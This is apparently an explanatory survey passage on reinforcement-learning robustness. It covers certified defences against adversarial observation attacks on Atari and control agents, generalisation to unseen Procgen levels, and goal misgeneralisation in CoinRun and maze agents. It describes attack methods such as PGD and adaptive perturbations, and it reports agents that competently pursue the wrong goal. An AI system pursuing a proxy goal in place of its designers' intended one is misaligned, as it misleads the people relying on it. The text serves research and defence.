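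The RADIAL paper acknowledges that its method covers only perturbations within a norm limit, not changes in the environment. It suggests calculating limits for rotations or changes in brightness and training on those instead. Its tests on new game levels were more encouraging than Korkmaz's results. In Fruitbot, a game that generates its levels automatically, agents trained with ordinary PPO and with RADIAL both averaged 26.1 on unseen levels. Under PGD at 5/255, the RADIAL agents scored 25.8 on those levels, compared with 8.5 for ordinary PPO. In Jumper, another such game, RADIAL agents scored slightly lower than ordinary PPO agents on new levels (3.9 compared with 4.2) and clearly lower on the training levels (6.6 compared with 8.7).

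## Can resistance to perturbed observations be proved?

A defended agent that keeps its score under PGD may still fail against an attack nobody has tried. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget, tried or untried, can change the agent's action or push its score below a stated value.

### One action or a whole episode

An action certificate gives a radius for one observation, and no perturbation smaller than that radius changes the agent's action. A return certificate covers an episode and gives a lower bound on the agent's average score, which holds as long as the attacker stays within the budget.

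If every observation in an episode has an action certificate, the agent plays as it would without an attack, so it gets the same score. But if even one observation lacks a certificate, the attacker may force a different action there and lead the agent into situations that nobody has certified. Guaranteeing a score would then require checking every possible continuation. If an attacker can force any of three actions at ten different steps, there are already 3¹⁰ = 59,049 continuations.

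Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that action certificates are also stricter than necessary. A Pong agent's moves hardly matter while the ball is moving away from it, yet changing one of them is enough to void the guarantee for the episode.

An action certificate doesn't show that the action is good. An agent that ignores the screen has a perfect certificate. Kumar and colleagues used sticky actions in their Atari tests because, without them, an agent could replay a memorised winning sequence and no perturbation would affect it.

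### Interval bounds

Interval bounds give an action certificate by tracking how far each number in the network can move. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and two Q-values:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.4)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

Q(up) = h₁ + h₂

Q(down) = 2h₂

If x is 0.6, the hidden units are 0.8 and 0.4, so "up" has a Q-value of 1.2 and "down" has 0.8. Suppose an attacker can shift x by up to 0.05, to anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65. Then h₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and h₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. The Q-value of "up" is at least 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, and that of "down" is at most 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. Because the lower bound for "up" exceeds the upper bound for "down", the agent goes up for every shift of x within this range.

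With a budget of 0.1, the same calculation gives a lowest value of 0.9 for "up" and a highest value of 1.0 for "down", so there is no certificate, even though the agent would still go up. The 0.9 combines the lowest h₁, which needs x to be 0.5, with the lowest h₂, which needs x to be 0.7. The action changes only when x falls by more than 0.133, but interval bounds stop certifying the action at 0.08. In a deep network this gap can grow from layer to layer, unless training keeps the bounds tight, as RADIAL's does.

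*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) used bounds of this kind while the agent was running. Its method, CARRL, calculates the lowest value each of a trained DQN agent's actions could have within the budget, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose turning left has a Q-value of 2 that could fall to 0.5, and waiting has a Q-value of 1.8 that could fall to 1.5. DQN would turn left, but CARRL would wait because 1.5 is higher than 0.5.

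The main test was a simulation in which the agent had to avoid a moving obstacle. With a larger budget, CARRL kept farther from the obstacle. The longer account, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), reports that a larger budget also led to fewer collisions under attack and under random noise. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that CARRL also recovered a sufficient score under attack in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

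Each decision took about 20 milliseconds, because the program checked 11 actions one after another. The network had only two layers of 64 units. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) consider CARRL suitable only for tasks with few inputs, which excludes Atari. CARRL's bounds apply to the network's own estimates of value, so they guarantee nothing about the score if those estimates are wrong.

### Randomised smoothing

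Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the agent's observation before the agent chooses an action. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's perturbation, the noisy observations have a similar distribution with or without an attack. So if the agent does something most of the time without an attack, it must still do it fairly often under attack. This argument doesn't require any analysis of the network's internal calculations.

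For an action certificate, CROP averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Rescale the averages so that 0 is the lowest value the network can give and 1 the highest, and write q₁ for the best action and q₂ for the runner-up. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius is 0.05 × (0.52 − 0.25), or about 0.014, measured in the L2 norm. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent, shifts each input by about 0.00008, or a fiftieth of one 8-bit brightness level. A larger σ increases the radius for given values of q₁ and q₂, but the added noise also blurs the picture and can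 bring those values closer together. Because the averages come from a finite sample, the certificate holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

CROP also uses its action certificates to certify a minimum return. For a given attack budget, it computes which actions the attacker could force in each situation, follows every resulting branch of the game, and takes the lowest score as the guarantee. This works only if the game is deterministic, and the number of branches can grow very large.

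A method that needs less computation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observations throughout many episodes and calculates a guarantee from the distribution of scores. If an attacker can change each observation by an L2 distance of at most ε in an episode of H steps, the median score under attack is at least as high as the score at quantile Φ(−ε√H/σ) without an attack, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If ε√H equals σ, that is the 16th percentile. In an episode of 400 steps with σ at 0.02, ε is then only 0.001 for the whole image.

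Wu and colleagues applied CROP to agents trained by nine methods. The certified budgets were much larger in Freeway than in Pong, partly because Freeway agents tolerated far more noise. The researchers tested σ up to 1.0 in Freeway, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most Pong agents. RADIAL had the best certificates in Freeway, and the convex-relaxation version of SA-DQN had the best in Pong. Some agents that scored equally well under PGD had very different certificates. In Pong, the branch search certified a score above zero only for small budgets.

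### Why an attacker who adapts needs a new proof

The original proofs for smoothing covered image classifiers, where the attacker picks a perturbation before the noise is drawn. The perturbation therefore only shifts the bell curve that the noisy images follow.

In a game, the agent's actions can reveal something about the noise. If a Pong agent moves up after the first frame, that suggests the noise made the ball look higher. The attacker can then perturb the next frame in one direction if the agent moved up and in the other if it moved down. Together, the two noisy frames no longer follow a single shifted bell curve, so the classifier proof doesn't apply.

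Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of adaptation can't break the guarantee. They first showed that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then gradually moved the perturbation budget from later frames to earlier ones, until all of it was in one pixel of the first frame, and showed that the worst-case probability stayed the same. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the size of the perturbation matters. The older calculation applies to the remaining attacker, which changes only that pixel.

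In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds noise once to each new frame and acts on the result. Let B be the attacker's L2 budget for the whole episode, which the attacker may concentrate on the most important frames. If the agent reaches a given score with probability p without an attack, then under attack it does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

An agent that wins 90% of its games with the noise is guaranteed to win at least 78% if B is half of σ, 61% if B equals σ, and 24% if B is twice σ.

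For a game with many possible scores, the program applies the formula to the probability of reaching at least each score and adds up the results. Suppose a Freeway agent makes at least one crossing with probability 0.99, at least two with 0.95, at least three with 0.8 and four with 0.5, and never makes five. Its average is 0.99 + 0.95 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.24 crossings. When B equals σ, the formula lowers the four probabilities to 0.91, 0.74, 0.44 and 0.16, so the certified average is about 2.24.

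### Certified budgets on Atari

Kumar and colleagues tested a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually after about 100 steps. The smoothed agent's certified win rate was higher than an undefended agent's win rate under an actual attack. When the smoothed agent was attacked, it did far better than its certificate guaranteed. The certificate may be loose, or the attack may have been weak, since noise also makes an agent harder to attack.

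The certificate became useless in full Pong, which runs to 21 points. The formula allows for a game in which one perturbation ruins everything that follows, but a lost point in Pong barely affects the next one. An attacker needs five times the total budget to disturb each of 25 points as strongly as a single point, because the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of points. The noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow with the number of points. Kumar and colleagues constructed a game in which their bound is exact, so no formula can improve on it without assumptions about the game.

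Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, trained agents specifically to get better certificates. The certified radius depends on the gap between the two highest Q-values, so CAMP adds a penalty when that gap is small. Widening the gap directly made the network overestimate Q-values. CAMP therefore trains a reference network in the ordinary way and trains the agent's network to imitate its choices with wider gaps.

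In CartPole, this made the certified score up to twice as high as training on noisy observations alone. The gains on Atari were smaller. The table shows the total L2 budgets at which those gains were most noticeable, with σ at 0.05 or 0.1 and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean scores come from agents that trained and played without noise.

| Game | Budgets with the clearest gain | Clean score, CAMP | Clean score, ordinary training | GPU-hours, CAMP | GPU-hours, noisy training only |
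|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, one point | 0.04–0.25 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 27.9 | 12.7 |
| Freeway | 0.15–0.40 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 29.8 | 14.6 |
| Bank Heist | 0–0.30 | not given | not given | 20.1 | 19.6 |

The formula for policy smoothing shows how quickly the guarantee shrinks in Pong. This example generously assumes that an agent still wins 91% of points when σ is 0.1. The middle column shows the budget spread evenly over every pixel of 100 frames.

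| Total budget | Change per pixel | Certified win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 0.00006 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.00012 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 12% |

The PGD tests in the previous section changed each pixel by up to 1/255 in every frame. Over 100 frames of 84 by 84 pixels, these changes can have an L2 norm of about 3.3, which is 13 times the largest budget in the table. RADIAL and SA-DQN agents still got a perfect Pong score, so the certificates cover much weaker attacks than these agents have withstood in tests.

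Noise also lowers an agent's score even without an attack. According to Wang and colleagues, the certified score of a smoothed agent is significantly lower than what the same agent can earn without noise. The equal clean scores in the table show only that CAMP does not lower scores when there is no noise.

Certificates also take time to compute. Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 episodes for each certificate, which at their reported speeds comes to about an hour for one-point Pong and 11 to 13 hours for the full game.

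### Certificates for risk-averse goals

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

(1/β) × log(average of exp(βR))

Here R is the return and β is a negative number that sets the degree of risk aversion. An agent that always earns 1 point has a value of 1. One that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same average return, but its value is 0.57 when β is −1.

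The method builds on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), which finds a return certificate by convex optimisation. The attacker's possible effects on the episode form a set that is hard to search, so the method finds the worst case in a larger set that is easier to search. The result may therefore be too pessimistic but not too optimistic. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, had proved that such an attacker is the worst case for their own bound.

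The experiments used a lunar lander, CartPole and a machine that needs repair, but no Atari games. Agents trained to be moderately risk-averse generally had higher certificates than agents trained for the best average, especially at larger budgets. This held even when the certificate was for the ordinary average. On the lunar lander, certificates improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

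The repair task suggests why. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision. An overly cautious agent repairs it so early that the cost outweighs the benefit. In January 2025, CAMP had already improved certificates instead of only computing them, though Li and colleagues believe theirs is the first attempt to do so.

### Attacks outside the budget

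Turning one pixel from black to white changes the observation by an L2 norm of 1, four times the largest Pong budget above. Certificates for budgets this small therefore don't cover the single-pixel attack that more than halved agents' scores in Breakout, even though a person could easily ignore the change.

These certificates also do not cover legal play by an opponent or changes to the game. A certificate could hold for every move of a ring attack, and KataGo would still lose its stones. A certificate for ordinary Pong does not guarantee the agent's score against the lazy opponent.

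## How is performance on unseen levels measured, and what improves it?

An agent can also fail on a level it has never played, even when nobody is attacking it. To measure this, researchers need a game with many levels, so they can train an agent on some and test it on others.

### Training levels and test levels

Most of this research uses a level generator, a program that turns a number called a seed into a level. The same seed always gives the same level. Researchers train an agent on levels from one set of seeds, then stop its learning and test it on levels the same generator makes from other seeds. The generalisation gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average on these unseen ones. For example, one agent completed 97.9% of its 500 training levels in the game CoinRun but only 70.5% of new ones, a gap of about 27 percentage points.

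Test levels from the same generator are new, but they vary in the same ways as the training levels. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this kind of test, which it calls interpolation, from extrapolation to conditions outside the training range. The paper varied physical parameters in six control tasks, including CartPole. For example, if the pole in CartPole is between 0.8 and 1.2 long during training, testing with a length of 1.1 is interpolation and testing with 1.5 is extrapolation. If several parameters vary, the extrapolation test puts all of them outside their training ranges at once.

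Agents trained with plain A2C or PPO interpolated fairly well, but extrapolation was harder. Packer and colleagues also tested two methods designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt trains only on the episodes with the lowest rewards, to prepare the agent for the hardest conditions. RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can work out the current conditions as it plays. The plain algorithms generalised better overall than either method. EPOpt helped only when combined with PPO, on tasks with continuous actions, and with one of two network designs. RL² was hard to train and didn't match the plain algorithms when given the same training resources. The result shows why a new method should be compared with a well-trained ordinary agent, but it may not hold for video games, because none of the tasks used images.

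### How many levels does an agent need?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Touching an obstacle or monster ends the level. The level generator picks one of three difficulty settings at random, then sets the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear based on that difficulty.

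Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so agents with more levels played each one less often. The table shows the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs. The small network has three layers of image filters, like a later version of DQN, and the larger one is the 15-layer network used with IMPALA.

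| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new | Larger network, training | Larger network, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the small network, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels falls from 33 points at 100 training levels to less than 2 at 16,000. About a third of that reduction comes from lower scores on the training levels, because the network can no longer memorise them all. The larger network keeps its training score near 98%, so almost all of the reduction in its gap comes from higher scores on new levels.

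The number of training levels an agent needs to perform well on new ones depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the area around itself, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only when agents trained on about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with many scattered coins, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 6,400 levels averaged 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones.

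### Procgen

A single game can't show whether a method works generally, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built Procgen, a set of 16 games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It includes CoinRun, mazes, shooting games and games modelled on Frogger and Ms. Pac-Man. Each game generates its levels procedurally, varying the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. An agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the usual "easy" test, or on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the "hard" test, and is then tested on levels drawn from the full family.

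PPO agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen ones. In many games, training on more levels also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to easy levels teaching skills that help with difficult ones.

They also imitated the usual way of training on Atari by giving the agent a fixed sequence of levels, instead of a random level in each episode, and letting it move on only when it completed a level. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

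Scores in the 16 games have different scales, so researchers usually convert them before averaging:

normalised score = (score − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R_max is roughly the best achievable score, and R_min is the score an agent can get without seeing the screen. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem in a maze, R_max is 10 and R_min is 3.5 in easy mode. A score of 6.94 becomes 0.53, and a score of 3.00 becomes −0.08.

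### When a gap is hard to interpret

Those two Heist scores come from *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), which compares trained agents with random play on the same levels. After 25 million steps of PPO on 200 levels, agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on new ones, where random play scored 3.15. Each Heist level scores either 0 or 10, so the trained agents completed about 30% of new levels and random play about 32%. An ordinary report would give the gap of 3.94 but wouldn't show that training had produced no measurable improvement on new levels.

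Comparing scores with chance also matters when ranking methods. In Heist, one network design had a gap between training and new-level scores that was 1.06 points smaller than another's, a statistically significant difference, but both played new levels at about the level of chance. Agents can also have a small gap and still play poorly. After 8 million steps, agents in CoinRun had a gap of only 0.02 but averaged 5.72 out of 10 on new levels.

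An agent's score on new levels can depend heavily on how it chooses actions. A PPO agent can sample an action according to its probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. An agent that always makes the same choice may get stuck repeating it. In Fruitbot, however, always taking the most probable action worked better. Keshari found that nine of eleven published Procgen programs that test on new levels use sampling without explicitly setting it where they run the test.

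Keshari worked alone with limited computing power, and the agents were weaker than usual in some games, partly because they were trained without a standard rescaling of rewards. But weak training probably doesn't fully explain the Heist finding, because the original Procgen agents also ended with low Heist scores on new levels in easy mode.

### Larger and better-designed networks

In the CoinRun table, the larger network raised the score on new levels from 70.5% to 80.3% with the same 500 training levels. It made no difference with 100 levels, so a better network helps only when the training levels are varied enough. An even larger network did better, but Cobbe and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond that size.

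On Procgen, widening the IMPALA network by factors of two and four, which multiplies the number of weights by about four and sixteen, made it learn faster and score higher on new levels. The small DQN-style network almost completely failed to train. In these games, the benefit of learning more useful features evidently outweighed any extra memorisation, a familiar worry about large networks in supervised learning.

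In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) improved results with fewer weights. They got the idea after a programming mistake removed most of the layer that follows the image filters and the agent still played well. In the double-width network, the filters produce 64 maps of 8 by 8 numbers, and this layer has a separate weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. It can therefore learn to respond differently to the same fish depending on whether it is at the top left or bottom right of the screen.

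Impoola replaces each feature map with its average, so the next layer receives 64 numbers instead of 4,096. This cuts the whole network from 1.44 million weights to 0.41 million. It also makes the agent's actions depend less on where objects appear. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted all the fish in the game Bigfish by the same distance, Impoola's action probabilities changed much less than the original network's.

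Across all 16 games in easy mode, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the original design, with 35% fewer weights. The gains were largest in games where the view doesn't follow the player, which fits the explanation about position. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the player, the original network did better early in training. Impoola also beat three other, more complex methods for improving large networks in the same test. Two of these gave no improvement over the original network, though their designers developed them for agents that learn Q-values rather than for PPO.

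In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) started with VSOP, an actor-critic method that encourages exploration. They gave the agent several past frames instead of one and used filters that extend across time as well as across the image, so the filters can respond to movement. With 16 frames and twice as many filters, the average normalised score on new levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64.

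This is a large gain for a change that has little to do with generalisation itself. It isn't clear how much each part contributed, because the final step changed the number of frames, the network's width and several training settings together. Cobbe and colleagues had found that giving PPO several frames made little difference on Procgen. When Jesson and Jiang gave PPO eight frames and the filters that extend across time, it didn't improve as VSOP had, and it did worse in some games. They didn't try the wider, 16-frame version with PPO.

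### Penalties and altered images

Several remedies for overfitting make memorising harder without changing the levels or the network's size. Cobbe and colleagues compared them in CoinRun, using the larger network and 500 training levels.

Both the L2 penalty and dropout noticeably reduced the gap. Farebrother and colleagues had already tried both on Atari agents. The L2 penalty adds w times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, and the best value of w was 0.0001. Dropout worked best when it switched off 10% of the units, but it helped less than the L2 penalty, even with twice as much training.

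Batch normalisation significantly improved performance on new levels. It rescales each layer's output using the average and spread of the current batch of images, so the same image produces slightly different values in different batches. This makes exact memorisation harder.

Image augmentation changes the training images in ways that shouldn't affect which action is correct. Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of each image with random colours. These rectangles often hid the patch of background that an agent used to recognise a level, so the agent had to use other information. This also raised the score on new levels. Which changes are suitable depends on the game. Covering part of the sky in CoinRun is harmless, but covering the only key in Heist could hide information the agent needs.

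Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty was only slightly better than using one of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this is because all three address similar causes of overfitting.

Comparing methods across papers is harder. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020), for example, ran most of its experiments on six Procgen games chosen for their large gaps between training and test performance. A gain on those games isn't comparable with a gain averaged over all 16, because a method has more room to improve where the gap is large.

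### Separate networks for policy and value

In many actor-critic agents, the policy and the value function share the layers that process the image. Sharing them can encourage memorisation because the two outputs need different information. Suppose two CoinRun levels look alike at the start and require the same first action, but one takes 50 steps to complete and the other 500. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a reward of 10, their starting positions are worth about 9.5 and 6.1.

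The network has to tell the levels apart to predict the value, and with only a few training levels it can do so from a detail such as the background. A policy that shares layers with the value function may come to depend on the same detail. Raileanu and Fergus's DAAC (2021) uses separate networks to avoid this. Results can also improve without separation, since Impoola's gains came from PPO agents whose policy and value function shared their image layers.

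### Wider exploration

An agent that explores more sees more of each training level. This should help it on unseen levels for the same reason that random starts helped the Amidar agent.

In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues added randomness either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by rewarding the policy for keeping its action probabilities more evenly spread. Each method improved the score on new levels more than the L2 penalty, dropout, batch normalisation or augmentation did. But these agents learned more slowly, so they were trained for 512 million steps, twice as many as most of the agents they were compared with. Adding randomness on top of the other methods brought little further benefit.

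Jesson and Jiang think exploration also explains why their changes to the network helped VSOP but not PPO. VSOP uses dropout to vary the agent's behaviour where the network is uncertain, which should produce more informative experience. If PPO keeps collecting nearly the same experience, a larger network may only memorise it better. This remains a hypothesis because VSOP and PPO differ in other ways, and Jesson and Jiang did little tuning of PPO with the new network.

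*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why PPO can stop improving. PPO collects a batch of experience, then updates the network several times on it. The paper argues that in some settings the batch eventually becomes a poor guide to which changes would improve the policy, even if exploration and network size are adequate. Smaller updates or more experience per update can solve this. With more than a million copies of the environment running in parallel, plain PPO kept improving for a trillion steps and far outperformed earlier methods in a complex, open-ended domain. If PPO has the same problem on Procgen, special methods may owe some of their advantage there to being compared with PPO agents that had stalled.

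### Has the gap closed?

The first CoinRun experiments closed the gap between performance on training levels and new levels by using enough training levels, but the gap persists when agents train on only 200 levels per game. Impoola's agents still did better on their training levels than on new ones in 2025, and Keshari's Heist agents were no better than random play on new levels in 2026. The 200-level test was still in use in August 2026, when *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* trained agents on levels 0 to 199 and tested them on levels from 200 onwards.

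Jesson and Jiang say their 2024 average of 0.64 matches or exceeds the best methods, but they relied on published results for most competing methods instead of running them. A score of 1 represents the reference level for good play, so 0.64 leaves a lot of room for improvement. The 0.36 shortfall isn't the generalisation gap, because an agent can also score below 1 on its training levels.

### The agent that ignores the coin

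Equal performance on training and new levels doesn't show what goal an agent has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin.

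Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent in a changed environment still acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal, and so earns little reward. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, such as falling into a pit or getting stuck. The difference matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do things that an incompetent one can't.

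Ordinary test levels couldn't have revealed the problem, because the standard generator puts the coin at the right-hand end of every level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" therefore earn the same reward in both training and testing. The best agents in the earlier table completed 98.3% of new levels, which is consistent with either goal. More levels from the same generator wouldn't help. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found the same failure.

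An L2 penalty doesn't reliably fix this either. In the earlier example of two identical features, weights of 1 and 1 had the same training reward as weights of 2 and 0, but only the second pair worked in a new level. The squares of the first pair add up to 2 and those of the second to 4, so the penalty is lower for the pair that fails.

Even a score on altered levels needs a baseline. When the coin was placed randomly, Armstrong and colleagues' agent got it on 59.1% of levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it on 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and pits. On one level, the coin was visible behind the agent, but it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

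Other tests by Langosco and colleagues produced different versions of the problem:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- In a game that rewards opening chests, keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.
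- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases.

The third case is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to look for lines, because training did not establish whether the shape or the colour mattered.

Calling these behaviours "goals" may also overstate what the agent has learned. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. This improved its results, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent isn't choosing the wall over the coin, because it has no information that the coin has moved.

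The most effective remedy for CoinRun was a small change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level. The maze required more varied training levels, because agents kept using the corner as a cue until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

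Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid collecting new rewards. Their program used images from altered levels to propose two goals, and a person picked the right one. After further training towards that goal, the agent got the coin on 71.7% of altered levels. Their company keeps the algorithm private. The agent had also trained on altered levels, so the result doesn't measure performance on a change it has never seen.

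Changing a few training levels is cheaper, but the designer has to suspect the wrong cue first.
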